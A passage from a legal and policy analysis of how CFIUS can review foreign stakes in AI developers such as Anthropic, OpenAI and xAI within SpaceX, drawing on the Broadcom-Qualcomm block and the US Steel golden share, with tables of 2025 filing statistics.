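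This structure makes it nearly impossible for a foreign investor to gain control by buying shares on the stock market. Anthropic can still grant a fund a board observer seat or other rights by contract. Such rights usually end when a company lists its shares, but the parties can agree to keep them.

### xAI inside SpaceX

xAI's foreign investors now own shares in a rocket company. SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026 in a deal that valued the developer at $250 billion, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*. xAI had itself bought X, formerly Twitter, from its founder Elon Musk's group of investors. Saudi and Qatari investors who helped Musk buy Twitter in 2022 could therefore end up as SpaceX shareholders through two later mergers.

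Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, invested $3 billion in xAI shortly before xAI's merger with SpaceX, for a stake of a little over 1%. The merger valued the rest of SpaceX at about $1 trillion, which reduced Humain's share of the combined company to roughly a quarter of 1%.

Shareholders of that size have almost no power over SpaceX. SpaceX's *DRS*, a draft of its registration statement, says that Musk's Class B shares let him elect a majority of the board, and that he also chooses the rest as long as he holds most of the combined vote. The Council of Institutional Investors (CII 2026) objected that the Class B shares' extra votes have no expiry date. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended filing from June, says that an investor or group needs at least 3% of the voting shares, about $53 billion of stock at the offering price, to put most kinds of proposal to a shareholder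 vote.

Access to information matters more here. According to the same filing, SpaceX's launch and satellite operations are subject to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which control exports of military technology. The company needs permission to show controlled technology even to its own foreign employees. That technology is critical technology under section 721, whereas xAI's training methods may not be. CFIUS therefore gained a firmer basis for reviewing small stakes when xAI's shareholders became SpaceX shareholders.

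Court records that ProPublica obtained show how hard it can be to find out what an investor has learned. At least a dozen people or entities with addresses in mainland China, Hong Kong or Russia bought interests in SpaceX between 2018 and 2021 through an American firm, Tomales Bay Capital. Their investments ranged from $800,000 to $40 million. Funds affiliated with Bracket Capital, which has money from the Qatari royal family, invested about $48 million, though the records do not show whether the family supplied that money.

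In 2021, the head of Tomales Bay offered one potential investor in China visits to SpaceX and a chance to interview its chief financial officer. A lawyer for the firm told ProPublica that its investors were passive and had received only financial information about their funds. The lawyer also said that most, if not all, were not citizens of Russia, China or any other foreign adversary. If both statements are right, most of these investments would probably fall outside CFIUS's jurisdiction. If the firm passed on technical details about rockets or satellites, CFIUS might be able to review some of the later investments. The earliest were made before the 2020 rules on non-controlling stakes, so CFIUS would find it harder to review them.

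According to testimony in the same case, SpaceX had accepted Chinese money if it came through the Cayman Islands or another offshore center. An offshore company makes the investor behind it harder to identify. SpaceX was stricter in its 2026 public offering, barring buyers from China and Hong Kong.

### Google, Meta and Microsoft

Foreigners own many shares in Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, but most bought them on the stock market and received no special rights. Norway's sovereign wealth fund is among the largest foreign holders, with a little over 1% of each company. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half of Alphabet's votes, and Mark Zuckerberg holds about 61% of Meta's. Microsoft has one vote per share and no dominant owner, so a large foreign shareholder could in principle have more influence there. Anyone who acquires more than 5% of a listed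 company's voting shares must generally disclose it publicly, which makes it hard to build such a stake in secret.

### Three AI cases: Rain, Cerebras and FTX

Rain was a small Californian startup that designed AI chips modelled loosely on the brain. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was an early investor. Prosperity7, a venture fund owned by Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, led a $25 million funding round for Rain in 2022. Bloomberg News reported in November 2023 that the Biden administration had made Prosperity7 sell its shares after a CFIUS review, and that an American investment firm, Grep VC, had bought them.

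CFIUS reports no presidential decisions in 2021, 2022 or 2023, so the fund must have left without a formal order from the President. The only known effect on Rain was the loss of a shareholder. No public account suggests that the government told the company what chips to design.

*Cerebras* makes very large AI chips. Sales to G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, made up 87% of Cerebras's revenue in the first half of 2024. When Cerebras filed to go public that September, G42 already owned a small stake and had agreed to buy another $335 million of shares. The companies submitted the share purchase to CFIUS, then changed the terms so that G42 would receive non-voting shares, and asked to withdraw the filing, arguing that CFIUS had no jurisdiction over such shares.

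Their argument was plausible but incomplete, since shares without votes can still come with technical information or a board observer. G42 was also such an important customer that Cerebras could hardly ignore it, which made the relationship harder to judge. Cerebras announced in March 2025 that CFIUS had cleared the investment, but by then the review had helped delay the public offering for months. A developer that urgently needs money may accept terms it dislikes just to end such a wait.

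FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that later failed, bought about 8% of Anthropic in 2021. Its bankruptcy managers sold the shares in 2024, first about two-thirds of the stake for a reported $884 million, then the rest later that year for roughly $450 million. Augment Pulse incorrectly gives the $884 million as the price of the whole stake. A company tied to Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, was the largest buyer in the first sale and paid $500 million for what was then about 3% of Anthropic.

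No CFIUS review of the sale is documented. The shares carried no voting rights, so unless the buyer received other rights, CFIUS probably had no jurisdiction. CNBC reported in March 2024 that Anthropic itself had ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds.

### What the filing counts show

CFIUS publishes how many filings involve investors from each country, but does not name the parties. Its 2025 totals are in two tables, one for full notices and one for the shorter declarations.

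| Investor's home | Notices, 2025 | Declarations, 2025 | Notices, 2023–25 | Declarations, 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 23 | 18 | 62 | 45 |
| United Arab Emirates | 18 | 6 | 61 | 15 |
| Singapore | 10 | 13 | 43 | 18 |
| Saudi Arabia | 4 | 3 | 10 | 6 |
| Qatar | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |

The Qatar Investment Authority bought into Anthropic in September 2025. Qatari investors submitted no notices to CFIUS that year, but they submitted one declaration, which may have concerned Anthropic or another deal. The parties could also have filed in 2026, so the lack of notices in 2025 doesn't show that CFIUS never saw the deal.

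CFIUS counts a notice again if the parties withdraw and refile it, as they did with 51 notices from 2025. Adding declarations to notices would also count some deals twice, because CFIUS asked for a full notice after 36 of that year's 140 declarations. The totals also cover every industry. Of the 61 Emirati notices over three years, 42 were in finance, information and services, a category that includes software companies but also insurers and real estate.

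Emirati investors use the CFIUS process often, and submitted three times as many notices in 2025 as British investors did. If MGX did not file its AI investments, it was probably not because it was unfamiliar with CFIUS. It may have concluded that its rights were too limited to make the investments reviewable.

### Which holdings look reviewable

SoftBank's stake in OpenAI is the most likely to be reviewable. OpenAI almost certainly holds enough sensitive personal data to be a TID US business, and Japan is not one of the four excepted states. SoftBank's share is too large for the passive-investor exception. SoftBank has committed more than $60 billion, so it very likely has a right to observe the board or influence decisions about OpenAI's data or technology. Any such right would probably make the investment reviewable. The case that SoftBank controls OpenAI is much weaker as long as the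 foundation appoints OpenAI's directors.

CFIUS could have jurisdiction over the Qatari, Singaporean and Emirati stakes in Anthropic, and over MGX's stake in OpenAI, if the funds receive more than financial reports and ordinary votes. It might treat MGX and the Mubadala-linked company as arms of the same government, but even their combined votes would be far too few to control Anthropic.

CFIUS does not appear able to review the Gulf holdings in SpaceX on the basis of voting rights alone. It could review them if an investor gained access to SpaceX's controlled technology, and in that case the parties might have been required to file before closing. Foreign funds' ordinary shares in Google, Meta and Microsoft are the least promising target for review.

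For most of the private stakes, shareholder agreements and side letters set out the foreign investors' rights. The public cannot see these documents, but CFIUS can ask the companies for them.

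## Running the review and finding a threat to national security

A case usually starts when the parties file, but if they don't, CFIUS has to find the deal itself. In 2025 it identified thousands of possible non-notified transactions, investigated 90 of them, opened official inquiries into 62 and requested a filing for nine. Its sources include press reports and commercial databases, so it is very unlikely to miss a sovereign fund's well-publicized investment in an AI developer.

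Once CFIUS accepts a filing, it has to meet these deadlines:

| Stage | Time limit | What happened in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | 30 days | CFIUS cleared 92 of 140, asked for a full notice in 36 cases and reached no conclusion in 11; the parties withdrew one |
| Review of a full notice | 45 days | CFIUS reviewed 207 notices |
| Investigation, if CFIUS needs longer | 45 days, plus 15 in extraordinary circumstances | CFIUS investigated 114 of the 207 and extended the deadline for eight notices |
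| President's decision, if CFIUS refers the deal | 15 days | The President decided two cases |

A full notice can therefore take up to 120 days, or 150 if the parties first file a declaration and CFIUS then asks for a full notice. The parties also normally submit a draft notice for comment before the 120 days begin, which adds more time.

CFIUS cleared 67 percent of all covered transactions in the first period, which lasts 30 days for a declaration and 45 for a notice, not counting days when a lapse in government funding suspended the deadline. A developer that takes money from a sovereign fund can't assume it will be in that majority. More than half of the full notices went to investigation, and the median case that closed at that stage took 91 days, nearly all the time allowed. The law also requires an investigation when a foreign government would gain control of the company, unless the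 Treasury and the agency leading the case jointly decide that the deal will do no harm. Most of the known sovereign stakes in AI developers look too small to trigger that rule.

### Withdrawing and filing again

At the end of an investigation, CFIUS must clear the deal or refer it to the President, unless the parties withdraw their notice with the committee's approval. If they then file a new notice, CFIUS has another 90 days. The statute does not limit how many times they can withdraw and refile.

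The parties withdrew 61 of the 207 notices from 2025, nearly all of them after an investigation had begun, and filed again in 51 cases. Usually CFIUS had told them that the deal posed a risk, and they wanted more time to consider CFIUS's terms. The parties abandoned the other ten deals, three for commercial reasons and seven because either CFIUS could find no terms that would remove the risk or the parties rejected the terms it proposed.

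The parties formally ask for the extra time, but it also helps CFIUS, which would otherwise have to settle its terms by day 90 or give up the negotiation. The parties seldom want to force a referral, because it leads to a public decision by a President whose own officials have advised that the deal is dangerous. Congress barred CFIUS from asking parties to withdraw and refile a mandatory declaration, except to correct material errors, but it set no such limit for notices.

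Delay is expensive for frontier developers because they spend money so quickly. Parties who file voluntarily can close the deal during the review, but they risk being ordered to undo it, and CFIUS can suspend a pending deal that may pose a risk to national security. Many investors will not pay until CFIUS clears the deal.

### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

CFIUS must analyze a deal's risk before it can suspend the deal, set conditions on it or refer it to the President. The statute requires the analysis to cover threat, vulnerabilities and consequences. The committee's regulations define the threat as the foreign person's intent and capability to harm national security. The vulnerabilities are the features of the American business that expose national security to harm, and the consequences are what could reasonably follow if that foreign person exploited those vulnerabilities.

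The threat analysis for an investment in an AI developer starts with the investor's owners. CFIUS considers whether a foreign government controls the investor, whether the investor has significant ties to third parties who might do harm, and its home country's record on weapons proliferation. It also considers whether the investor has bought into several companies in one sector. That matters for Abu Dhabi's MGX, which has stakes in three rival developers. The United Arab Emirates is an American partner, so CFIUS might worry less about Abu Dhabi's intentions than about whether technology could pass from there to China.

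The vulnerabilities depend on what the developer has and what the investor could access or influence. A frontier developer may hold model weights, unpublished training methods, the private conversations of millions of users, and information about its government customers. A fund that receives only quarterly accounts cannot access any of these through its shares. A board observer who hears about a planned training run or a security breach can learn much more, and an investor with a veto over contracts could interfere with a service that an agency depends on.

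The consequences would depend on the asset. A foreign military could run stolen weights on its own computers, and no one could take them back. An intelligence service could search users' conversations for officials with debts or secrets. If an investor forced a developer to drop a government contract, the damage would depend on how easily the agency could switch to another supplier. Takiguchi (2026), in *Economic Security as National Security*, cites the economist Theodore Moran's argument that a foreign purchase poses no credible threat if many dispersed suppliers sell easily substitutable products. By that test, a foreign stake in most software companies would pose no credible threat, but a stake in a frontier developer might, because there are only a handful of them.

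All three parts have to be present. A hostile investor can do little without access, while a friendly investor with extensive access may still be a risk if someone else can steal from it or pressure it.

The Director of National Intelligence analyzes the threat, normally within 30 days after CFIUS accepts a notice. The statute requires CFIUS to let the Director work independently, and gives the Director no vote. The voting members may have interests of their own. The Pentagon, a voting member, was in open dispute with Anthropic in 2026. Any member that sees an unresolved security concern must recommend action and support the recommendation with a risk analysis. An agency with a grievance against a developer could therefore prolong a case, but it would have to explain what danger the foreign investment creates.

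### What the President must find

One of the two findings the President must make is that credible evidence leads the President to believe that the foreign person acquiring the interest "might take action that threatens to impair the national security". This is a low bar, because the President needs no proof that the investor has done anything wrong or plans to.

Congress made this finding even easier to reach in 2018. The amendment history in Counsel Stack's *Authority to review certain mergers, acquisitions, and takeovers* shows that the finding previously had to concern "the foreign interest exercising control". It now covers a foreign person who would acquire any "interest" through a covered transaction. This matters for AI developers because hardly any of their known foreign investors appear to have control. A President can now make the finding about, for example, a fund with a 2% stake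 and a board observer.

The President must also find that other laws, apart from the emergency-powers statute IEEPA, do not provide "adequate and appropriate authority" to deal with the danger.

Export controls are the obvious test of this finding. If the only fear is that a fund will obtain a developer's weights and send them abroad, and Commerce already requires a license for that transfer, the developer could argue that the government has the power it needs. It could add that the government has used this power against a frontier model, since Commerce applied export controls to two of Anthropic's models for 18 days in June 2026.

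The argument is weaker than it looks because section 721 relies on the export-control lists to identify critical technology, and Congress passed the current export-control statute and the 2018 CFIUS reforms as parts of the same defense act. If an export control were enough to rule out action under section 721, the President couldn't block investments in the companies whose technology Congress most wanted to protect. Export controls also don't address much of the danger. They can forbid a transfer, but they don't take away an investor's board seat or stop it from vetoing a contract, and they generally don't protect users' health records.

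The developer would have a better case if the investor had no rights in the company and the government feared only one kind of transfer, which already required a license. CFIUS is supposed to clear a deal when other laws adequately address the concern, so the developer could make this argument long before the case reached the President. After that point, the argument would be much harder to win, because the statute leaves the adequacy of other laws to "the judgment of the President" and bars courts from reviewing that finding or the finding of a threat.

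### How far "national security" stretches

Neither the statute nor the regulations define national security. The statute specifies only that the term includes homeland security and its application to critical infrastructure. It also lists factors for CFIUS and the President to consider, such as defense production, critical technologies and American technological leadership, and allows them to consider any other factor they think appropriate.

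CFIUS is supposed to consider only national security. O'Melveny's *A New Paradigm for CFIUS* (2025) notes that CFIUS, unlike its counterparts in some other countries, is not allowed to apply a "national interest" or "economic security" test. But many things can affect national security. Freshfields' *President Trump blocks Broadcom takeover of Qualcomm despite re-domiciliation efforts* (2018) lists purchases of hotels, insurers and a pork producer among those that met with long investigations, conditions or abandonment. Some hotels are near sensitive sites, and insurers hold sensitive data. Presidents can also block buyers from allied countries, as President Biden did in January 2025 when he blocked the Japanese company Nippon Steel's purchase of US Steel.

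O'Melveny now advises clients to consider politics as well, including whether the investor's home country is negotiating a trade deal with the administration and whether the U.S. government might use the review as leverage. Both questions are relevant to the Gulf funds, whose governments have much other business with Washington.

### Broadcom and Qualcomm

The closest precedent for an AI case is probably President Trump's decision in March 2018 to block Broadcom from taking over Qualcomm. Both companies made chips. Qualcomm was American and a leader in 5G, then the next generation of mobile networks. Broadcom was legally based in Singapore, but most of its staff and property were in the United States. It had announced at the White House, with Trump beside its chief executive, that it would move its legal home to the United States.

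Broadcom first offered to buy Qualcomm in November 2017. When Qualcomm refused, Broadcom nominated its own candidates for election to Qualcomm's board. On January 29, 2018, Qualcomm asked CFIUS to review the campaign to elect them, without Broadcom's agreement. On March 4, two days before the shareholder vote, CFIUS started its own review of the whole takeover and ordered Qualcomm to postpone the shareholder meeting for 30 days. It also ordered Broadcom to give five days' notice before taking any step toward moving its legal home, because Broadcom might no longer be a foreign person after the move.

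In a letter the next day, the Treasury explained the committee's concerns about the bid, which was by then worth $117 billion, according to BNN Bloomberg (2018). CFIUS feared that Broadcom would load Qualcomm with debt and cut its long-term research, which would weaken it in the contest to set 5G standards. Dechert's *Trump Administration Blocks Broadcom’s Attempted Takeover of Qualcomm* quotes the letter's warning that this would "leave an opening for China to expand its influence". The Treasury did not accuse Broadcom of planning to steal anything, but it also cited risks from the company's relationships with unnamed "third party foreign entities" (quoted in Hughes Hubbard's *Broadcom-Qualcomm Blocked Deal Shows Expanding CFIUS Reach in High-Tech Sector*). Broadcom pledged $1.5 billion for 5G and related work. On March 12, six weeks after Qualcomm's filing, Trump prohibited the takeover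 and barred Broadcom's candidates from the board.

Takiguchi doubts that CFIUS had jurisdiction over a campaign for board seats when the companies had signed no deal. He also finds the security case weak because an American private equity firm might have cut Qualcomm's research just as deeply, Broadcom's ties to China were much like Qualcomm's, and CFIUS could have made Broadcom promise to maintain research spending. He suspects that Qualcomm used national security as a defense against an unwelcome bidder.

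The comparison with an American buyer is a good criticism of the policy but not a complete legal answer. The statute requires the President to ask what the foreign buyer might do, but not to find that no American buyer would do the same. His point about research spending is harder to answer, since a binding promise would have directly addressed the harm CFIUS described.

The order makes it easier for a President to argue that losing technological leadership is itself a threat to national security. If a foreign investor about to gain control of a frontier developer planned to cut its research budget, the government could rely on much the same reasoning. It might even try this argument against a foreign investor who wanted the developer to release models more slowly for safety. But Broadcom was seeking control of Qualcomm, and a fund with 3% of a developer and no veto could not carry out either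 plan.

Trump's order also left Qualcomm's managers in charge. It blocked Broadcom's takeover but did not require Qualcomm to spend more on 5G.

### The 2022 order and the 2025 investment policy

President Biden's Executive Order 14083, of September 2022, directs CFIUS to pay particular attention to supply chains, technological leadership, investment trends across an industry, cybersecurity and Americans' sensitive data. The instruction on investment trends may matter most for AI. CFIUS might see little danger in a foreign government's small stake in one developer, but more if the same government were also buying into all of that developer's rivals.

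President Trump issued the America First Investment Policy in February 2025 to attract money from allies and partners while keeping China out of sensitive technology. It provides for a "fast track" for investors from selected friendly countries who put money into advanced American technology, as long as they keep their distance from foreign adversaries. To carry out the policy, the Treasury began piloting the Known Investor Program that year, collecting detailed information from investors before they submit a deal for review.

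SoftBank of Japan and GIC of Singapore, which back OpenAI and Anthropic respectively, look like natural candidates. The Gulf funds may be too, if they can satisfy the Treasury about their dealings with China. An older rule also helps repeat investors. If the Director of National Intelligence has analyzed an investor in the past 12 months, the Director may give CFIUS basic information about the threat instead of a full new analysis.

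The policy makes it more awkward for the administration to use these investors as a reason to intervene in an AI company. The government would have to explain why a fund it had vetted and whose money it had invited had become dangerous. New owners, newly acquired rights or new intelligence could explain the change, but a disagreement with the developer would not. The policy also favors conditions that companies can complete within a set time over open-ended duties, so it is poorly suited to supervising a developer for years. But this President or the next can change the policy, because it is not a statute.

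### The threat has to come from the investor

No matter how broadly a President interprets "national security", the required finding must concern what the foreign person might do. Similarly, CFIUS may set conditions only to reduce a risk that the deal creates.

Suppose a developer's American chief executive refuses to let the military use its models to choose targets. A foreign fund owns 3% of the company, with ordinary votes and no special rights. Even if the President sincerely believes that the refusal endangers the country, it is no evidence that the fund might do harm, because the fund did not cause the refusal and cannot reverse it.

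If the fund has a contractual right to veto defense work, however, the President could reasonably find a threat, because the fund might use its veto to deprive the military of something it needs. Even so, the natural remedy would be to remove the veto or make the fund sell its stake, and the chief executive could go on refusing defense work after the fund had left.

A case is harder to judge when the fund has no veto but the company badly needs its money. If the fund warned that it would not invest again unless the company turned down military work, the warning would be credible evidence of foreign pressure. Without such evidence, the government would be guessing that an American executive was acting to please a shareholder.

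A President determined to act could still make the finding, and the bar on judicial review would make it very hard to challenge. But officials would have had to prepare a risk analysis before CFIUS could refer the deal. CFIUS must also send the Director's analysis of the threat to the House and Senate intelligence committees once it concludes action on the case. If the Director found no danger from the investor, members of Congress would be able to read that in the analysis.

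## Setting conditions on the company: mitigation agreements and the US Steel golden share

When CFIUS finds a risk in a deal, it usually tries to agree on terms with the parties before anyone asks the President to block the deal. The terms go into a mitigation agreement, which lawyers also call a national security agreement. In 2025 CFIUS cleared 15 notices this way, and the President decided only two cases. These agreements are the government's main way of using a foreign stake to shape how an American company operates.

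Section 721(l)(3) (U.S. Code, 2022) lets CFIUS, or the agency leading a case for it, negotiate conditions with any of the parties or impose them, and then enforce them.

### Whom the terms can bind

A developer is a party to any deal in its own shares, so CFIUS can impose duties on the developer as well as the investor. It often has to, because a foreign fund can promise not to look at a model's weights, but only the developer can restrict access to them.

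CFIUS may also fine the American company for breaching an agreement. In 2024 it announced a $60 million penalty against T-Mobile US, whose main shareholder is Germany's Deutsche Telekom. T-Mobile had signed an agreement in 2018 in connection with its merger with Sprint. It later failed to prevent unauthorized access to some sensitive data and did not report some of the incidents promptly.

Because CFIUS may "impose" conditions, it does not need the developer's signature. But a developer that dislikes the terms can usually call off the deal before it closes. If it does, CFIUS may set only terms that carry out the abandonment and reduce any risk the deal has created. For instance, it might require the investor to return technical documents it received during the negotiations.

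Abandoning a deal is harder after closing, when the developer may already have spent the money. CFIUS can also impose interim conditions on a completed deal while it or the President is still considering the case.

The Treasury chooses the lead agency, which negotiates, monitors and enforces the terms. If the Treasury chose the Pentagon for a case about a developer that sells to the military, one of the developer's customers would draft the conditions the developer must meet.

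### The risk must come from the deal

CFIUS may set terms only to reduce a national security risk that "arises as a result of the covered transaction". Lawyers call this required link a nexus.

Suppose a developer's computer security is so poor that Chinese hackers could steal its model weights. That danger existed before a Gulf fund bought a stake, so the purchase does not give CFIUS a general right to make the developer fix it. But if the fund's engineers will have accounts on the developer's network, the poor security makes the deal itself more dangerous, and CFIUS can demand improvements. Its risk analysis must cover the American company's vulnerabilities, so its terms can reach well into a developer's operations as long as officials can link the harm to the investor.

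CFIUS must also determine that the terms resolve the concern. It considers whether the terms are likely to be effective, whether officials can verify that the parties comply, and whether officials can monitor and enforce the terms. None of these tests limits how much the terms may cost the company.

### The usual terms

The CFIUS annual report for 2025 lists the kinds of terms that the committee used that year, without naming the companies. These would matter most to an AI developer:

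- limits on who may see certain technology, systems or sensitive information, and on what the company may share with the investor;
- separate computer networks for the company and the investor;
- a rule that certain facilities and equipment stay in the United States, and that the company notify the government and wait for its non-objection before moving stored data;
- a security officer, director or board observer whom the government approves;
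- a proxy agreement or voting trust, under which other people exercise the foreign owner's votes;
- a promise to keep supplying the government for a set period, and to consult it before certain business decisions;
- government approval before the investor acquires more shares or rights.

Most of these conditions restrict the investor or protect something from it. The supply promises limit the company's own choices the most. A chipmaker may have to keep making a product for some years. An AI developer could have to keep giving an agency access to a model after it would have preferred to retire the model or end the contract. Whether the developer could still forbid certain uses would depend on the promise's wording.

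CFIUS adopted agreements or conditions for 25 of the 207 notices filed in 2025, or about 12 percent:

| What happened | Notices |
|---|---|
| CFIUS cleared the deal after the parties signed an agreement | 15 |
| The parties abandoned the deal and signed an agreement covering the remaining risks | 2 |
| The parties abandoned the deal, with conditions in force until they had done so | 5 |
| CFIUS imposed interim measures during its review | 2 |
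| The President prohibited the purchase and ordered divestment | 2 |

These rows add up to 26, presumably because one notice is counted in two of them. Either way, CFIUS attached no terms to nearly nine in ten notices.

Dechert said the America First Investment Policy may lead CFIUS to use narrower mitigation terms, such as letters of assurance. But the firm warned against crediting the policy for the 2024 decline in mitigation, which came before the policy.

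### Monitoring, penalties and the end of an agreement

At the end of 2025, CFIUS was monitoring 234 agreements and conditions. Since 2019, the Treasury has assigned itself and at least one other agency to monitor each new one. On 40 site visits in 2025, officials interviewed executives and staff, inspected records and checked who could access particular buildings and computer systems. Companies may also have to report their own suspected violations, answer requests for information and admit outside auditors. If the parties hire an outside monitor, CFIUS must ensure that the monitor owes them no fiduciary duty, meaning a legal duty to put their interests first.

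Besides reopening the case, CFIUS can respond to a breach by negotiating a plan to fix the problem, asking a court for an injunction, or requiring the party to file its covered transactions for the next five years, including those for which filing would otherwise be voluntary. The filing requirement would be a heavy burden for a frontier developer that raises foreign money every few months.

CFIUS can also impose fines. Under a rule that took effect in December 2024, the maximum fine for breaching an agreement is the largest of $5 million, the value of the transaction, and the value of the violator's interest in the American business. If a fund paid $24 billion for its stake in a developer, the maximum would be at least $24 billion for each violation. A company's lawyers have to consider that maximum, even though the T-Mobile penalty, the largest CFIUS has announced, was far smaller.

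An agreement binds a company's successors. If xAI had signed one before SpaceX acquired it, SpaceX would probably have inherited the duties.

The Treasury Secretary and the lead agency must periodically review each agreement and end or change it if the threat no longer requires it. In 2025, CFIUS terminated 23 agreements and conditions and materially modified four. If a foreign fund sold all its shares in a developer, the developer would have a strong case for termination, but it could not end the agreement itself. Unless an agreement has an expiry clause, it lasts until CFIUS ends it "in its sole discretion".

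### How US Steel's buyer got from a block to a deal

In December 2023 Japan's Nippon Steel agreed to buy US Steel for $14.9 billion, including debt. It offered $55 a share, about 40% above the market price, and US Steel's shareholders approved the sale by a large majority in April 2024. The United Steelworkers union opposed the sale. President Biden, Vice President Harris and Donald Trump also opposed it, in an election year when Pennsylvania, US Steel's home state, was closely contested.

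To satisfy CFIUS, the companies proposed in September 2024 that most of US Steel's directors be American, including three independent ones, according to a news report in The Sun Malaysia. The committee's members could not agree on whether conditions would be enough, and in December they referred the deal to Biden.

Biden prohibited the purchase on January 3, 2025, but his order reserved the President's authority to issue further orders. The companies sued. On April 7, President Trump told CFIUS to conduct a new review of the deal. Weil (2025) points out that his memorandum cited the authority Biden had reserved. Freshfields called the new review an unprecedented intervention in the CFIUS process.

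CFIUS sent Trump its recommendations on May 21. On June 13 he allowed the purchase on condition that the companies sign a national security agreement, and the deal closed on June 18.

The block had improved the government's bargaining position. Spotlight PA (2025) reported that the possibility of a permanent block pushed Nippon Steel to promise more investment and to accept the golden share. A President who blocks a stake in an AI developer could reserve the same authority and then offer to lift the block if the parties accept conditions.

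The full agreement is confidential, but the companies published its main points, which *Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement* (Friedman, McAllister and colleagues, 2025) summarizes. Nippon Steel promised about $11 billion of new investment in US Steel by 2028. US Steel would remain an American corporation with its headquarters in Pittsburgh and enough US production capacity to meet market demand. US citizens would hold its key management posts and most of its board seats. Nippon Steel also promised not to stop US Steel from bringing trade cases. Three independent directors would form a security committee to supervise compliance and report to the board and the government.

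### The golden share

US Steel also issued one special share to the government. It pays no dividends, is not transferable, and carries votes only on the matters below. This makes it different from the equity in AI companies that recent proposals would have the government own.

The holder may appoint and remove one independent director. The company also needs the holder's written consent for a list of decisions, which S&P Global (2025) and Newsio (2025) took from company filings:

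| What US Steel may not do without consent | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Change its name, move its headquarters from Pittsburgh or reincorporate abroad | None reported |
| Move production or jobs outside the United States | None reported |
| Close, idle or sell its Granite City plant in Illinois | Until June 18, 2027 |
| Close, idle or sell its other plants | Until June 18, 2035 |
| Cut employees' base salaries | Through 2030 |
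| Reduce, waive or delay $10.8 billion of the promised investment | None reported |
| Buy an American competitor or supplier | None reported |
| Make material changes to where it gets its raw materials and steel in the United States | None reported |

The rules on closing plants have exceptions for temporary shutdowns and acts of God, and the sourcing rule has exceptions for changes that help the company in certain circumstances. S&P Global also describes a price floor that stops the company from selling steel on the spot market for less than 85% of a six-month average.

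While Trump is President, the consent must come from him or a person he names. After that, the power passes to the Treasury and Commerce Departments. Trump (2025), in *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*, chose William Kimmitt, an under secretary of commerce, to exercise these powers. He also appointed David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, to the board seat. US Steel is itself a party to the national security agreement, along with Nippon Steel and the government, so the terms can bind the American company directly.

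### Stopping a decision and ordering one

Except for the right to choose a director, the powers in the table are vetoes, which only let their holder stop what someone else has proposed. The share therefore does not give "total control", although Trump told reporters that it does. S&P Global's summary mistakenly lists closing and idling plants among the government's rights, when the government's right is to prevent US Steel from doing so.

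The political scientist Bauerle Danzman took a position between these two in *Did Trump effectively nationalize US Steel with his 'golden share'?* (2025). She argued that the government had not nationalized the company, because it took no ownership from anyone and would not run daily operations, but that its vetoes now gave it control. She doubted that the government could enforce all of its rights, and asked how officials would make Nippon Steel pay if it stopped investing during a slump.

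The government soon used the share. In early September 2025, US Steel told the 800 workers at Granite City that the plant would stop operating in November but that they would still be paid. According to AIST's *Trump Uses 'Golden Share' to Halt U.S. Steel Granite City Shutdown* (2025), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned the chief executive that the administration would not allow the shutdown. US Steel reversed its decision on September 19 and said it would keep sending steel slabs to the plant "indefinitely".

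This case shows that a veto can work much like an order when a company wants to stop something it already does. Officials could stop US Steel from closing a mill, so the company had to keep paying to supply it, even though they could not order the company to open one. A veto over ending contracts could likewise force an AI company to keep serving a government customer, and a veto over releases could keep a finished model off the market, but no veto could make a company start training a model it did not want to build.

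The investment promise is different because it requires Nippon Steel to act. CFIUS can ask a court to enforce such a promise, so it is closer to an order than anything in the golden share. An AI agreement could include a similar promise to spend a set amount on American data centers, but the promise would still have to address a risk posed by the foreign investor.

### Do the US Steel terms answer a foreign risk?

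The *Harvard Law Review* article *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation* defends the golden share as lawful. It first argues that the statute is broad, since CFIUS may impose "any" condition that resolves the security concern and the executive branch decides what that concern is. Because Congress expressly granted this power, the President's authority is at its highest under Justice Jackson's test. The article adds that the companies consented and that many of the same terms had appeared in earlier CFIUS agreements.

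David Plotinsky, who once led the Justice Department's foreign investment reviews, largely agreed, telling S&P Global that the golden share was meant to achieve much the same as many ordinary CFIUS agreements. However, he knew of no other case in which CFIUS had required capital spending.

In *The Nippon-U.S. Steel Deal, a Golden Share, and Magic Beans*, Heifetz, a former national security official, rejects much of this. He sees no risk from Nippon Steel that justified requiring American directors, domestic production or a veto over moving facilities abroad, though he accepts that CFIUS often imposes such conditions. He finds no security value in protecting salaries or in stopping US Steel from moving its headquarters to another American city, and he calls the investment requirement opportunistic. O'Melveny considers the investment promise and the golden share a major shift in how the government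 uses CFIUS.

Others trace the problem to Biden's decision to block the deal. MassPoint argues that the decision lacked a specific finding about Nippon Steel. Biden's statement stressed the value of an American-owned steel industry, which is a reason to object to any foreign owner but little evidence of what Nippon Steel might do.

Both sides are partly right, because some terms relate more closely to the buyer's nationality than others. The promise about trade cases has an obvious link, because a Japanese steelmaker might not want its subsidiary to seek tariffs on Japanese steel. The veto on moving production abroad has a plausible link, since Nippon Steel owns mills in other countries. The link is weaker for plant closures in general, since US Steel shut down Granite City's last working blast furnace in 2023, while it was still American-owned. The salary rule and the ban on leaving Pittsburgh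 for another US city have almost nothing to do with the buyer's nationality.

The *Harvard Law Review* article may well be right about how a court would rule. But the nexus requirement limits nothing if officials can choose the terms first and then describe the risk to fit them. The companies' consent does not by itself make the terms lawful, because an agency has only the powers that Congress gave it. Consent mainly makes a lawsuit unlikely, since a buyer that has finally won approval has little reason to challenge the terms. As a result, no court has ruled on the golden share.

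The precedent is also weaker for a developer with a small foreign shareholder. Nippon Steel bought all of US Steel, so it could close plants, cut pay, move production, and arrange for US Steel to issue the golden share. A fund that owns 3% of a developer could do none of these things, and CFIUS would need the developer's cooperation to create a golden share. Under the voting structure in Anthropic's filing, for example, a proposal that needed a general stockholder vote could not pass without the founders' support.

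### TikTok, the closest software case

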